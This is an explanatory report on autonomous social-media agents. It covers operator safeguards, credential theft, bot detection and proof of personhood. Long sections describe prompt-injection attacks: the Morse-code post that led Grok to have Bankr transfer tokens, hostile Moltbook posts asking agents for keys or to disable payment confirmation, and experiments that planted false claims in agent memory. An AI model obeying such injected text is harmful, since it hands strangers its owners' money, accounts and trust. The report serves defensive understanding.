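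Another fault is gradual drift. If an agent can rewrite its own persona, many small edits could add up to an account that the operator would not have approved at the start. Kellogg lets Strix change its files without permission but requires it to save every change in a version-control system, so Kellogg can see what changed and restore earlier versions. Kellogg is stricter about the program's code. Strix can write and propose changes, but Kellogg has to install them by hand. This is slower, which Kellogg says is not a problem.

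A heartbeat also keeps an agent running when it has nothing worthwhile to do. Strix's output became repetitive over Christmas 2025, when Kellogg was away and had given it little structure. Kellogg and Strix confirmed this with the Vendi Score, a measure of how varied a set of items is. Kellogg concludes that Strix appears autonomous but collapses without human interaction. Other designs might do better, since this was only one agent over one holiday. An operator who plans to leave an agent unattended for weeks should still consider having it post less when its recent posts start to resemble one another.

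### Ready-made connectors

In 2023, iammatthias used a lot of trial and error to give a language model about a dozen actions it could take on Bluesky. Connectors, which are software with such actions already built in, now remove most of that work.

Some connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for programs to list their tools and for models to request them. AT-bot includes an MCP server with 31 tools for Bluesky, covering logins, posts, replies, feeds, searches and follows. Each tool has a description of the information it needs. A user who connects the server to a compatible assistant can ask in ordinary language for a post, and the model selects the tool. The claims about AT-bot's reliability come from its developer, p3nGu1nZz.

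Peter Steinberger's OpenClaw uses skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts. OpenClaw Tutorials' *Module 7* describes a Farcaster skill with more than 20 scripts for posting, searching, reading feeds and fetching whole conversations. After the user enters Neynar credentials, a single command publishes a post.

OpenClaw also supplies the timer, called the heartbeat. By default, the heartbeat runs the model about every half hour and prompts it to read a checklist the user has written in a plain text file. If the list includes checking Farcaster and answering questions, the model can use the skill to do so. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a short code and OpenClaw sends no message. The user writes instructions in ordinary sentences and fills in a few settings, but does not have to program the loop.

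Cloudseeding requires about as little setup. The operator creates and edits a settings file, prepares the agent and starts the program. The settings include optional fields for a description of the automation and the name of a responsible party, so an operator can disclose both without extra programming.

A connector lets the model post, but it also lets somebody run an agent without having thought about duplicate replies, overlapping checks or stolen credentials. The operator still has to find out whether the connector keeps a record of answered posts or limits posting. A checklist instruction such as "do not reply twice" is less reliable than a check in the code, because the model has to remember the earlier reply and follow the instruction every time.

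### Precautions and their cost in autonomy

The easiest precaution is a trial run. Void's test mode runs the agent without publishing anything and keeps its notification queue, so the operator can read the replies it would have sent. A few minutes in a similar mode, with one unread mention, would have exposed the fault in AT Protocol's tutorial.

#### A daily cap

A daily cap on posts limits the harm from faults that nobody has predicted. The program counts its posts and stops when it reaches the cap. With a cap of 50, the tutorial's agent would have stopped after answering the same mention 50 times in 50 minutes. That is still far too many replies to one person, so a separate cap for each person or conversation helps more.

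The cap on replies has to be in the program, where the model cannot change it. Once the agent reaches the cap, it stops replying. This can happen on an unusually busy day, or because a stranger deliberately uses up the allowance by asking 50 pointless questions. Servers also set limits, but these are meant to protect the service, and an agent can annoy a great many people while staying within those limits.

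#### Replies only to those who ask

Bluesky tells developers to let a bot like, repost or reply only when the user has tagged it. The tutorial's agent complies because it ignores everything except mentions. The rule makes the firehose much less useful to a conversational agent, which could find an interesting discussion but not join it unless tagged.

Tagging is also an imperfect sign of consent. If Ben tags an agent in an argument with Alice, she may receive a reply she didn't ask for. With Void, people in her position can use the hashtag #voidstop. If Void's program finds it in the posts it fetches, it skips the mention before the model sees the conversation. Operators can also restrict Void to a list of approved accounts or set a maximum thread length. The list stops strangers from starting a conversation, which suits a private assistant but defeats the purpose of a public one.

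Two agents can keep replying to each other even if each posts only when another account addresses it. Void's program treats a reply to one of its posts as something to answer, and if another agent does the same, the exchange has no natural end. Void's README describes a partial remedy in which the agent responds only 10% of the time to accounts on a list that the operator maintains.

This kind of limit is easy to get wrong. A version of Void's code contains a rule that gives the program a 10% chance of replying in conversations with known bots, but the developers had switched it off because it was flagging ordinary users. The rule would also have delayed most replies instead of preventing them. The program left skipped notifications in the queue and would have tried again on the next cycle, so it would have replied after 10 tries on average, probably within a few minutes. To avoid this, a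 program has to record a decision not to answer as final.

#### A human approval queue

With an approval queue, the model writes drafts and a person decides which to publish. freeCodeCamp has a general tutorial for building an agent loop that requires a person's approval before the output goes to any other system. The reviewer can catch mistakes that a cap cannot, such as a false accusation in an otherwise normal reply.

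Having a person approve every post is the most demanding precaution, since the agent can no longer post without someone present. At 10 seconds per post, a person would have needed about 83 hours to read Void's first 30,000 posts, and people who approve thousands of harmless drafts tend to stop reading carefully. A sensible compromise is to let the agent answer direct questions by itself, but hold posts for approval if they contain links, name people outside the conversation or start a new conversation. This delays only those posts, but the program needs a reliable way to recognise them.

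#### A stop switch

An operator needs to be able to stop an agent quickly, possibly from a phone. Void's model has a tool that shuts the program down, with a stated reason. This could help if the model detects that something has gone wrong, but it should not be the only switch because a malfunctioning model may not use it. A stranger might also prompt the model to use it. If the operator has set the computer to restart the program whenever it exits, the agent will start running again.

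The operator should be able to stop the agent regardless of what the model outputs. The simplest method is to stop the program on the computer where it runs. Revoking the credential also works if the operator cannot reach that computer, or if someone has copied the credential to another one. On Bluesky, an access token already issued may keep working until it expires, so the operator should both stop the program and revoke the credential. On Nostr, the operator can only stop the program, which does not prevent someone from posting with a copied key.

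An off switch does not limit an agent's autonomy until somebody uses it, but it depends on a person noticing a problem, and an agent that posts every minute can do a lot of damage overnight. The operator could limit the damage by having the program pause itself when it posts unusually often or when the operator has not checked in for a day. The agent would then sometimes stop unnecessarily and stay silent until the operator came back.

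## How public posts and stolen keys can take over an agent

A well-built agent can still do harm if an outsider takes control of it. The outsider might write a post that the agent treats as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. Or they might steal the agent's credential and post from another computer, where the operator's caps and stop switch have no effect.

### Instructions and content in one prompt

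When Alice tags an agent, its program combines the operator's instructions, the agent's memory and Alice's post into one prompt. The program can put markers around the post showing its source, but the model receives everything as text, and no mechanism forces it to follow only the operator's instructions and treat the post as information. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. If Alice's post resembles an instruction closely enough, the model may follow it.

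Fortune (2026) reports that attackers can hide instructions in harmless-looking text, sometimes so that human readers cannot see them. On a decentralised network, anyone can open an account and direct a post containing such text at an agent. If the agent reads the firehose, the attacker may not need to tag it.

An agent that falls for such a post may act on it, because it holds credentials, whereas a chatbot would just write something odd. Tran (2026) points out in *Lessons from Moltbook* that an attacker may inherit whatever permissions the agent already has. Many agents built with OpenClaw are also personal assistants, so an attacker could use a post on a social network to reach their owners' email, calendars and files.

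### From a public post to a transfer of money

An attack in May 2026 shows how an agent can be taken over, from start to finish. It took place on X, which is centralised, but the attacker relied on the kind of public posts that any network carries.

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers people who tag it on X. Bankr is a program that carries out cryptocurrency transactions people request in posts. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. According to a statement by Bankr's team in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, whoever controls the X account controls the wallet.

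Grok's wallet held a Bankr membership token that let it make larger or more varied transfers. BeInCrypto reports that the attacker had sent the token as a gift. The attacker then posted a Morse code message to Grok. Grok responded by instructing Bankr to make a transfer, and Bankr sent the attacker three billion units of a token called DRB. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values them at $150,000 to $200,000. AMBCrypto later reported that the attacker had returned an estimated 80% to 88% of the money under public pressure, though official statements had not fully confirmed this.

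CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* stresses that the attacker never obtained the wallet's private key. Bankr correctly identified the account that made the request, but could not tell whether anyone responsible for that account wanted the transfer. Cryptographic signatures on Farcaster and Nostr have the same weakness. If a stranger's post persuades an agent to publish something, the agent's program signs it with the right key and every server accepts it.

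### Moltbook

Most of the evidence about hostile posts comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents that launched on 28 January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in communities called submolts, while people are only supposed to watch. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw. An operator connects one by giving it a few instruction files from the site, which explain Moltbook's API and schedule its visits. The agents check in every four hours, according to Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* (2026), so they read strangers' posts several times a day with nobody present.

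People can use the API too. Tenable's researcher wrote a small program, registered several accounts and posted as an agent, and nobody objected. Tran cites figures from the security company Wiz showing that only about 17,000 people owned Moltbook's 1.5 million accounts. The site has always had a single owner. *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported that Meta agreed to buy it in March 2026.

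#### The count of 506 injection attempts

Tran and others cite a count of 506 prompt injection attacks in Moltbook's first 72 hours. The count comes from *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, which Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam of the Norwegian research laboratory Simula released on 31 January 2026. They collected 19,802 posts and found instructions aimed at AI readers embedded in 506 of them, or 2.6%. The instructions they describe mostly asked agents to upvote a post or follow an account.

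Riegler and Gautam found that one account wrote 17 of the 28 comments (61%) in a single category, comments with commands for Moltbook's API. Tran overstates this finding, writing that a single actor was responsible for most of the prompt injection activity. The most prolific source they name among the 506 posts was a different account, thehackerman, with 60. Riegler later said in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* that people had instructed both accounts to behave this way.

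The count of 506 posts is also incomplete, because Riegler and Gautam had fewer than half of the site's posts. *When Agents Talk*, the study by 10a Labs, used a larger collection and found 1,884 posts from a single injection campaign, all made on 31 January by thehackerman and a related account.

#### The 10a Labs study

10a Labs collected 228,684 posts from more than 39,500 accounts between 28 January and 13 February. A language model sorted the posts into benign and harmful, then divided the harmful ones by type. It classified 41,793 posts, or 18.28%, as toxic, manipulative or malicious.

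This figure is much higher than the share of posts that tried to take over an agent. Manipulative posts, which included flattery, appeals to fear and anti-human rhetoric, made up 12.88% of the total. 10a Labs warns that the model may have put too many posts in this category, and when its reviewers checked about 400 posts, this was the category they disagreed with the model about most often. Another 3.7% were toxic, meaning insults and harassment. Only 1.48%, or 3,378 posts, were malicious, and a security specialist reviewed those separately.

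The researchers grouped the malicious posts into 74 classes. Some asked agents for their API keys or told them to run commands on their owners' computers. Others promoted untrusted skills, or free access to a model through a server that could record everything the agent sent. The largest classes were a trading scam and false predictions of civilisation's collapse, so even the 1.48% includes posts that were not attempts at a takeover. Many of the harmful posts appeared in ordinary discussions about trading or agents' tools, so an agent could not avoid them by staying out of a few bad communities.

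Other counts differ widely. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports injections in 10.07% of 137,014 items. One account produced 27% of the injections in the paper's first, smaller sample but only 3.1% in the full one. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) searched about 483,000 posts and comments for attack patterns and found 15,915 attacks. They classified only 3.7% of these as prompt injection and 61.5% as API commands, which they counted separately. Because the results depend so much on the sample and the definition, no single percentage is a reliable estimate of an agent's risk.

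#### Did agents obey?

These studies counted hostile posts, but an agent can read a hostile post without acting on it. 10a Labs did not try to measure how many agents acted on the posts.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues classified replies to attack posts and found that 4.9% were compliant, 7.5% warned other agents or reported the attack, and 17% discussed its ideas as philosophy. But an agent that agreed in a reply may not have acted, and one that obeyed without replying would not be counted. They also report that attack posts had six times the average score of other posts. This is weak evidence that agents favoured them, because one post described in the study revealed a flaw that let a program cast many votes at once.

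Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes an attempted theft on Moltbook. An account posted a story about an abusive owner and claimed to reveal the owner's wallet key. Agents that looked through the account's other threads would find instructions to create a tool for sending cryptocurrency, with the confirmation step turned off. Zenity Labs could not verify that any agent sent money. Some agents recognised the attack and warned others in the comments.

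Tenable's researcher tried to get agents on Moltbook to reveal details of their computers and to run a command. The researcher had "minimal success", though they did get some information, and saw no sign that attackers were compromising agents on a large scale. Agents on Moltbook routinely encountered hostile instructions, but nobody has shown how often those instructions worked.

### False claims that enter an agent's memory

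An attacker may be able to influence an agent with a false claim instead of an instruction. In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether a false claim that an agent reads during a heartbeat can change the advice it later gives its owner. They used the version of OpenClaw from 24 January 2026, which runs heartbeats in the same session as the owner's conversation. So text the agent reads in the background can still be in the prompt when the owner next asks a question, although the chat window normally does not show it.

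The researchers built a private copy of Moltbook so no real agents would see their false posts. They set up five OpenClaw agents with different personas, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, and wrote nine posts. Three recommended software versions with known security flaws, three promoted fictional financial services with hidden weaknesses, and three cited academic papers that did not exist. After an agent read a post during a heartbeat, the researchers gave it a related task and checked whether it relied on the false claim.

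In the first experiment, the researchers gave the agent the task immediately, in the same session. They varied whether a moderator had written the post and whether all the comments agreed with it. Agreement in the comments had the larger effect, and an attacker with several accounts can easily fake it. When a moderator had written the post and every comment agreed, the post misled the agent with a bold persona in 61% of runs and the agent with a sceptical persona in 17%.

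The second experiment tested whether the claim would carry over into a new session. The agent read the post, did some unrelated tasks and then, in most conditions, received a request to save its notes. It never saved the claim without a request. It saved the claim in 27% of runs after a casual hint to write down anything interesting, and in 91% after an explicit request to review the session and update its memory file. In a new session after the explicit request, the claim misled the agent in 76% of runs, or in 42% when the agent could search the web.

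The third experiment was more realistic, with one false post among 20. Even after the explicit request, the agent saved the false claim in only 29% of runs. The claim later misled the agent in 18% of runs, or 11% with web search. These figures are imprecise because each condition had only 45 runs (five agents and nine posts), so 18% represents eight runs.

The finding that agents saved nothing unless asked may not apply to agents such as Void and Strix, which update their memories on their own. They could therefore save a false claim, although nobody has tested this.

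The study used a replica of Moltbook and models from one family, and Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged most of the answers. OpenClaw's developers have since proposed removing heartbeats from the session's history when they find nothing to report. This would leave less outside text in the history, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue that the risk remains as long as heartbeats and conversations share a session.

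### Stolen credentials

Agents sometimes publish credentials themselves. For *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) searched 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments. They found 48 strings that looked like API keys, 140 that looked like passwords and seven possible seed phrases, which are lists of words that can restore a cryptocurrency wallet. Their software matched patterns, so some may have been examples or fakes.

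A thief can collect far more from a badly protected server. Wiz found about 1.5 million access tokens exposed in Moltbook's database, according to Tran. Anyone with an agent's token could edit or delete its posts, or publish new ones containing hostile instructions. Moltbook has since closed the leak. Tran also describes malware in hundreds of OpenClaw skills, some of which copied wallet keys and saved passwords from the user's computer.

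#### Two keys in one file

Neynar's toolkit lets agents register themselves on Farcaster. It saves the owner key, which controls the account and the wallet's money, in the same plain-text file as the signer key. The toolkit restricts which users of the computer can open the file, but this may not help if the agent follows instructions in a hostile post to open it, because the agent often runs with its owner's permissions.

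This gives up most of the protection of a separate signer key. The example code in Neynar's guide even loads both keys for every post, probably so the wallet can pay Neynar's fee. Neynar advises operators to set up their own secure storage for serious use, and operators can turn off automatic saving. A safer design would pay from a separate wallet with a small balance and keep the owner key on another device.

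Keys can also leak from an app that the account's owner trusted. Neynar's *External Schedly app compromise* describes a case in which someone leaked or misused the secrets that let an app post for its users, and says the app's developer seemed to be malicious. Neynar kept the signer keys themselves in encrypted storage, and it can cut off such an app by replacing its API key.

#### What a thief gains and what the owner can recover

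| Stolen credential | What the thief can do | What the owner can do | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| App password (AT Protocol) | Post, delete posts, follow people and edit the profile | Delete the password and create another | Posts the thief deleted, unless the owner has a backup |
| Signer key (Farcaster) | Post, like, follow and edit the profile | Remove the key with a transaction from the owner's wallet | Everything the agent posted with that key |
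| Owner key (Farcaster) | Transfer the account, add signer keys and spend the wallet's money | Use a recovery address, if one is in place | The money, and possibly the account |
| Private key (Nostr) | Everything the owner can do | Start again with a new key | The account and its followers |

A stolen app password is the easiest credential to recover from, because once the operator deletes it, the thief soon loses access and the agent's own posts stay up. Removing a stolen Farcaster signer key erases the agent's posts made with that key as well as the thief's. An operator can limit this loss by switching to a new key from time to time without removing the old one, but must keep every old key safe.

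A thief with the owner key can transfer a Farcaster account to a new address immediately. The owner can get it back only with a recovery address whose key the thief does not hold. Neynar's guide for agents has no step for choosing a recovery address. Recovering the account would not bring back money the thief had already sent elsewhere.

On Nostr, an owner whose key is stolen can announce a new one, but the thief can use the old key to publish a competing announcement with an equally valid signature. Followers need other evidence to decide which is genuine. An owner whose Nostr name is tied to a web domain can list the new key on the website, which the thief does not control.

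### How far Moltbook's evidence applies elsewhere

Prompt injection is a risk on any network where agents read strangers' posts, because it depends on how an agent works. An OpenClaw agent with a Farcaster skill can run on the same heartbeat as one on Moltbook, and may also have a wallet. The memory experiments are relevant to any agent that reads posts in the same session where it helps its owner.

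The percentages from Moltbook probably do not apply to the AT Protocol. Almost every reader on Moltbook was supposed to be an agent, so one hostile post could reach thousands of them. Agents are much rarer on the AT Protocol, so most readers of such a post would be human. An attacker there would do better to mention a particular agent directly, and could use bot labels to find one.

A leak on the scale of Moltbook's is less likely on a network without a central database. But Bluesky hosts most accounts on the AT Protocol, and Neynar stores signer keys for many Farcaster apps, so a breach at either company could still affect many accounts. Nostr users who keep their own keys avoid this risk, though nobody can help them if a key leaks.

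Cleaning up after an attack is harder on a decentralised network. Moltbook's owner can delete a hostile post for everyone and repair the site in one place. On Mastodon or Nostr, copies can remain on other servers or relays after one deletes the post. An agent may also have already saved the text in its memory. The agent's operator therefore has to provide most of the protection.

### Defences and their limits

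An agent's security depends partly on its model. In tests of OpenClaw that The Decoder reported in early 2026, the program scored 39 out of 100 for security with Claude Opus 4.5, 4 with Codex 5.1 Max and 2 with Gemini 3 Pro. With Gemini 3 Pro, 91% of injection attacks succeeded. Even the best score was too low to justify giving an agent control of valuable accounts. Newer models may do much better or worse, so an operator should test the model the agent uses.

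Instructions to be sceptical are free and helped considerably in the heartbeat study. However, the sceptical agent still accepted false claims in a sixth of runs when the post had a moderator's backing and unanimous comments. Web search helped less consistently. It reduced errors in new sessions, but in the first experiment the bold agent made more errors on financial questions with search available than without it. The agent could decide not to search, or trust the post over what it found.

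Riegler and Gautam recommend filtering out posts that contain hidden tags or commands. Such a filter would catch crude campaigns like thehackerman's. It would probably miss a message in Morse code unless it decoded the message, and it cannot catch a false claim that contains no command.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suggest running heartbeats in a separate session, recording where each memory came from, and showing owners what the agent read in the background, but they did not test any of these. Recording sources looks especially useful for a social agent, because the program could then stop a memory from a stranger's post from influencing a payment or a change to the agent's persona.

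Limiting an agent's permissions limits what an attacker can gain, though it does not make the model harder to fool. An agent that sends small tips, for example, does not need access to its owner's savings. If its wallet holds $5, a successful injection can steal at most $5 from it. Larger payments should require a person's approval, and the program has to enforce this where the model cannot change it, because the attack that Zenity Labs found tried to switch confirmation off.

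## Who stands behind an automated account

When an agent posts a link to a scam, its operator may have intended this, a stranger may have injected an instruction to do so, or a thief may be using the agent's key. Readers and moderators usually cannot tell which happened, and they may not even know whether an agent runs the account.

### Four questions about an account

People who ask whether an account is "real" could mean any of four things:

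- Is it the same account as before?
- Does a program run it?
- Who operates it?
- Does that operator run other accounts?

Whether an account is automated, who runs it, how many other accounts they run and whether its model or operator has changed are largely separate questions. A newspaper's headline bot is automated, but readers know who runs it. One person could type every post by hand from 20 accounts with invented names. An agent can also keep the same account for years while its operator changes the model, rewrites the persona or sells the account to someone else.

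Four common signals help with different questions:

| Signal | Same account as before? | Automated? | Who operates it? | Other accounts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DID | Yes, even after a change of name or host | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Domain handle | Partly, since an account can change its handle and a domain can change hands | No answer | Yes, if readers already know who owns the domain | Sometimes, if several accounts share a private domain |
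| Verification badge | No answer | No answer | Yes, if the issuer checked who the owner was | No answer |
| Self-declared bot label | No answer | Yes, if the operator is honest | No answer | No answer |

The value of a verification badge depends on who awards it. Bluesky and organisations it has approved give badges to notable accounts they consider authentic. X sells its blue badge with a subscription, so the badge mainly shows that somebody paid. Even a careful check covers only the account's owner, who can later let an agent write the posts.

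The bot label is the only one of these signals that concerns automation, and operators who want to deceive people will leave it off. A missing label is therefore very weak evidence that an account belongs to a person.

### Moltbook's 17,000 owners

The leak of Moltbook's database also exposed its record of who owned each account. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register agents in bulk with a simple program, because the site did not limit the rate of registration.

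The average is misleading about the accounts that were posting. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), a study from Tsinghua University in Beijing, initially counted 22,020 agents that had posted or commented by 5 February. These agents had 18,651 owner accounts on X, or about 1.2 agents per owner. Most of the 1.5 million registered agents had probably never posted, and a few people could have registered most of the total in very large batches.

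The 18,651 owner accounts may belong to fewer people, because some people may have opened several X accounts to register more agents. Li found that 31% of the owner accounts had no followers, and another 7% had names that looked machine-generated. The names of 167 agents were variations of "coalition_node", which could mean they shared an owner, though strangers can choose similar names.

Ownership figures cannot show whether agents act autonomously. A person could start 88 agents and leave them all to run unattended, while someone with a single agent could dictate every post. Fortune nonetheless presented Wiz's ownership figures as evidence that the vast majority of the agents "were not autonomous at all". Wiz also found that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was a program or a person, which is better evidence against the site's claims.

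Autonomy is a matter of degree. *When Agents Talk* compares a Moltbook agent to a "programmable persona". An agent that posts spam without a prompt may be doing what its operator configured it to do.

### What posting times can reveal

Li tried to separate posts that agents made on their own from posts that people had prompted. OpenClaw agents visit Moltbook on a timer, so Li expected unattended agents to post at regular intervals. People can prompt an agent at any time, which should make the intervals less regular.

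The measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between posts divided by their mean. Suppose two accounts each post five times over 16 hours:

| Account | Intervals between posts | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 3 and 5 hours | 4 hours | 1 hour | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 |
| B | 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours | 4 hours | 5.2 hours | 5.2 ÷ 4 = 1.3 |

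Both accounts post every four hours on average, but Li's method classifies A as autonomous because its score is below 0.5, and B as human-influenced because its score is above 1. Scores in between are ambiguous. Dividing by the mean makes scores comparable between an agent that posts hourly and one that posts daily.

The revised study of 12 February covers 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over 14 days. Li could classify only the 9,838 agents with at least five posts and excluded the other 82%. Of those classified, 15.3% were regular, 54.8% were irregular and 29.9% were in between.

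Li also traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness and a mock religion called Crustafarianism. None of them began with a clearly regular account, and Li concludes that people were behind most of them. The timing evidence for this is weak because only four of the six accounts that started the themes had a timing score. If 15.3% of accounts are regular, four accounts chosen at random would include no regular ones about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

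#### Problems with the timing method

Li had no set of posts known to come from people or from unattended agents, so the study relies on indirect checks. In the first version, irregular accounts were more likely to have owners with no followers and to post promotional material. These associations disappeared in the larger sample. Li interprets this as a sign that timing, content and ownership measure different things, but their disappearance also removes two reasons to believe that timing measures human influence.

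The main remaining check is a shutdown of about 44 hours at the start of February, after which every owner had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after it ended were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. The 36.9% figure appears to come from the smaller, earlier sample. In the revised sample, 54.8% were irregular, so the difference is probably smaller. An owner who reconnects an agent quickly may also just be paying attention, without writing its posts.

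Other research shows that automated accounts can act at very irregular intervals. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined the 100 most active Moltbook agents that were still posting near the end of its data collection. It classified 99 of them as irregular, although many acted more than once a minute. It used a lower threshold and counted comments as well as posts, but the busiest agent had performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is faster than any person could type.

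*Autoreflection* (2026) lists ordinary reasons for an unattended agent to post irregularly. The agent may be answering a mention, retrying after a rate limit, or hosted on a laptop that its owner has closed. It can also check the site on schedule and decide not to post. Irregular posting is therefore only weak evidence that a person is writing the posts, although very regular posting around the clock is good evidence of automation.

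The method would probably work badly on agents on Bluesky. The timing of Void's posts depends on when people tag it, and Strix does not post after most heartbeats, so Li's thresholds could easily put both in the human-influenced group. The same thresholds would classify a scripted bot that posts the weather every morning as autonomous.

Timing may be more useful for finding accounts that share an operator. Four Moltbook accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32% of those Li had collected by 5 February. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Nearly all of this activity took place on one day. Li concludes that one person controlled all four accounts. This is plausible, although their comments were no more alike than would be expected from separate operators. Moderators on other networks could look for the same pattern without deciding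 who or what wrote the text.

### Detection from text and behaviour

Researchers usually evaluate detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

Detectors do badly on single short posts. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) presents a set of 12,000 posts about nine disasters, including human posts, the same posts after light AI proofreading, and AI posts based on the same facts. Fourteen off-the-shelf detector configurations had AUCs between 0.40 and 0.52. When set to flag few human posts as AI, the best configuration caught only 3.6% of the AI posts.

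Training a detector on disaster posts raised its AUC to 0.82, but the detector seems to have relied heavily on superficial clues. A much simpler program using seven features, such as length, punctuation and hashtags, reached 0.78 at telling original human posts from factual AI ones. After Zhou and Zhan evened out these features, the trained detector's score on that comparison fell from 0.73 to 0.59. An operator could likewise make an agent's posts harder to detect by telling it to write shorter posts with more hashtags.

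AI-written text is easier to detect when it is longer. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labelled these essays as AI-written, but they made more mistakes when a "mixed" label also counted as AI use. Most posts on Mastodon or Bluesky are far shorter than an essay, and many people use AI to correct or translate what they write.

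#### Judging whole accounts

A detector can do much better if it combines many posts from one account. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had language models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users, then trained detectors on the results. On a separate set of tweets from real AI-powered bots, their best detector had an AUC of only 0.72 for single posts. Averaging the scores for each account raised the best AUC to 0.99, and 20 posts per account were enough for about 0.97.

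Those bots, from a 2023 set called Fox8-23, were unusually easy to catch because their own messages had revealed that they were automated. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that their detectors may struggle with newer bots, and they found that text from larger models was harder to detect.

*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that combines text with profile details and patterns of posting, replying and reposting. It classified 98.46% of accounts correctly on Fox8-23 and 97.5% on a set of simulated bots. Profile details alone did just as well on Fox8-23 and better, at 99%, on the simulated bots. The human accounts in Fox8-23 were collected several years before the bots, and the profile details include the date an account opened, so the detector may have learned partly to tell older accounts from newer ones.

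Wang and colleagues tested only English-language Twitter accounts. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that standard tests often exaggerate how well bot detectors work, and suggests harder ones, such as training a detector on X and testing it on Mastodon. Mastodon administrators should look for such a result before trusting any of these scores.

People are also unreliable at detecting bots. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, analysed a five-day experiment on a private social network with 80 bots that learned to avoid detection. The 86 people who took an active part had an average F1 score of about 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a high score means finding most of the bots with few false accusations. Combining people's reports with AI predictions worked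 better than either alone, which suggests that user reports are worth collecting even if most individuals are poor judges.

### Why a good detector still flags many people

TRACE-Bot's tests used equal numbers of bots and humans. Agents are probably much rarer on an ordinary social network, so a detector's mistakes matter more there.

The published scores for Fox8-23 imply that TRACE-Bot caught 225 of 228 bots in the test and wrongly flagged 4 of 228 humans. That is a detection rate of 98.7% and a false-positive rate of about 1.75%. Suppose a network has 100,000 accounts, of which 1% belong to agents:

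- The detector flags 987 of the 1,000 agents.
- It also flags 1,737 of the 99,000 humans.
- Only 987 of the 2,724 flagged accounts, or 36%, belong to agents.

Nearly two-thirds of the flagged accounts would therefore belong to people, even though the detector is right about more than 98% of accounts. The result depends heavily on how common agents are:

| Agents per 100,000 accounts | Agents flagged | Humans flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are agents |
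|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 1,753 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 987 | 1,737 | 36% |
| 10,000 | 9,868 | 1,579 | 86% |

If 1% of accounts are agents, the detector must wrongly flag no more than about one human in 900 for 90% of its flags to be correct. A test with 228 humans is far too small to show this accuracy. The measured false-positive rate of 1.75% is based on four mistakes, so the true rate could be well above or below it.

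A flag can still be a sensible reason for a moderator to review an account, but not for suspending it automatically. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that nobody should use their models for automated bans. A detector may also wrongly flag the same users repeatedly because of something they have in common, such as writing in a second language with AI help.

### Accountable operators and proof of personhood

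Some proposals ask operators or users to supply evidence instead of relying on detection. The simplest is a two-way public link, in which the agent's profile names its operator and the operator's own website or account names the agent. NostrAgent's signed records serve a similar purpose. Readers can then complain to a particular person, and an agent can benefit from its operator's reputation.

Scammers will not volunteer who runs their accounts. A server could require operators to identify themselves on every account with a bot label, but some would remove the label instead. Hobbyists may also have good reasons not to publish their names, especially if their agents discuss politics or attract harassment.

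A registry could instead check each operator's identity, keep it private and disclose it only to a court. This would protect operators from the public, but the registry would become a target for hackers. Moltbook had problems with both verification and privacy. It linked agents to X accounts, many of which looked disposable, and then exposed the email addresses of owners who had linked their accounts.

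#### Proving that a user is human

Proof of personhood lets somebody show that they are a distinct human being, ideally without revealing which one. An issuer first checks the person, for instance by inspecting a passport or scanning their eyes, and gives them a digital credential. When Alice joins a server, her phone uses the credential to produce a mathematical proof that she has been checked. It also produces a code that is always the same for Alice on that server but different everywhere else. The server can refuse a second account with the same code, and two servers cannot compare codes to find out that Alice uses both.

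Requiring a different person's credential for each account would make a Sybil attack on one server much harder, since an attacker would need 10,000 people's credentials to open 10,000 accounts. It would not show that account holders write their own posts. Someone could pass the check and then give their password to an agent, or sell their credential to someone who runs one.

Decentralisation also makes it harder to limit how many accounts a person has. If Alice can have one account on each server, she can have thousands across Mastodon. A single code for the whole network would prevent this, but it would also let every server link her accounts. Someone who uses one account for work and another to talk about an illness could no longer keep them separate. The servers would also have to agree on which issuers to trust, which would give those issuers some of the central control that these networks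 were meant to avoid.

World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, is the best-known attempt to do this on a large scale. It scans people's irises with a device called the Orb. Iris scans are especially sensitive because people cannot change their irises after a leak. Authorities in Kenya in 2023 and Spain in 2024 ordered World to stop collecting scans because of concerns about personal data.

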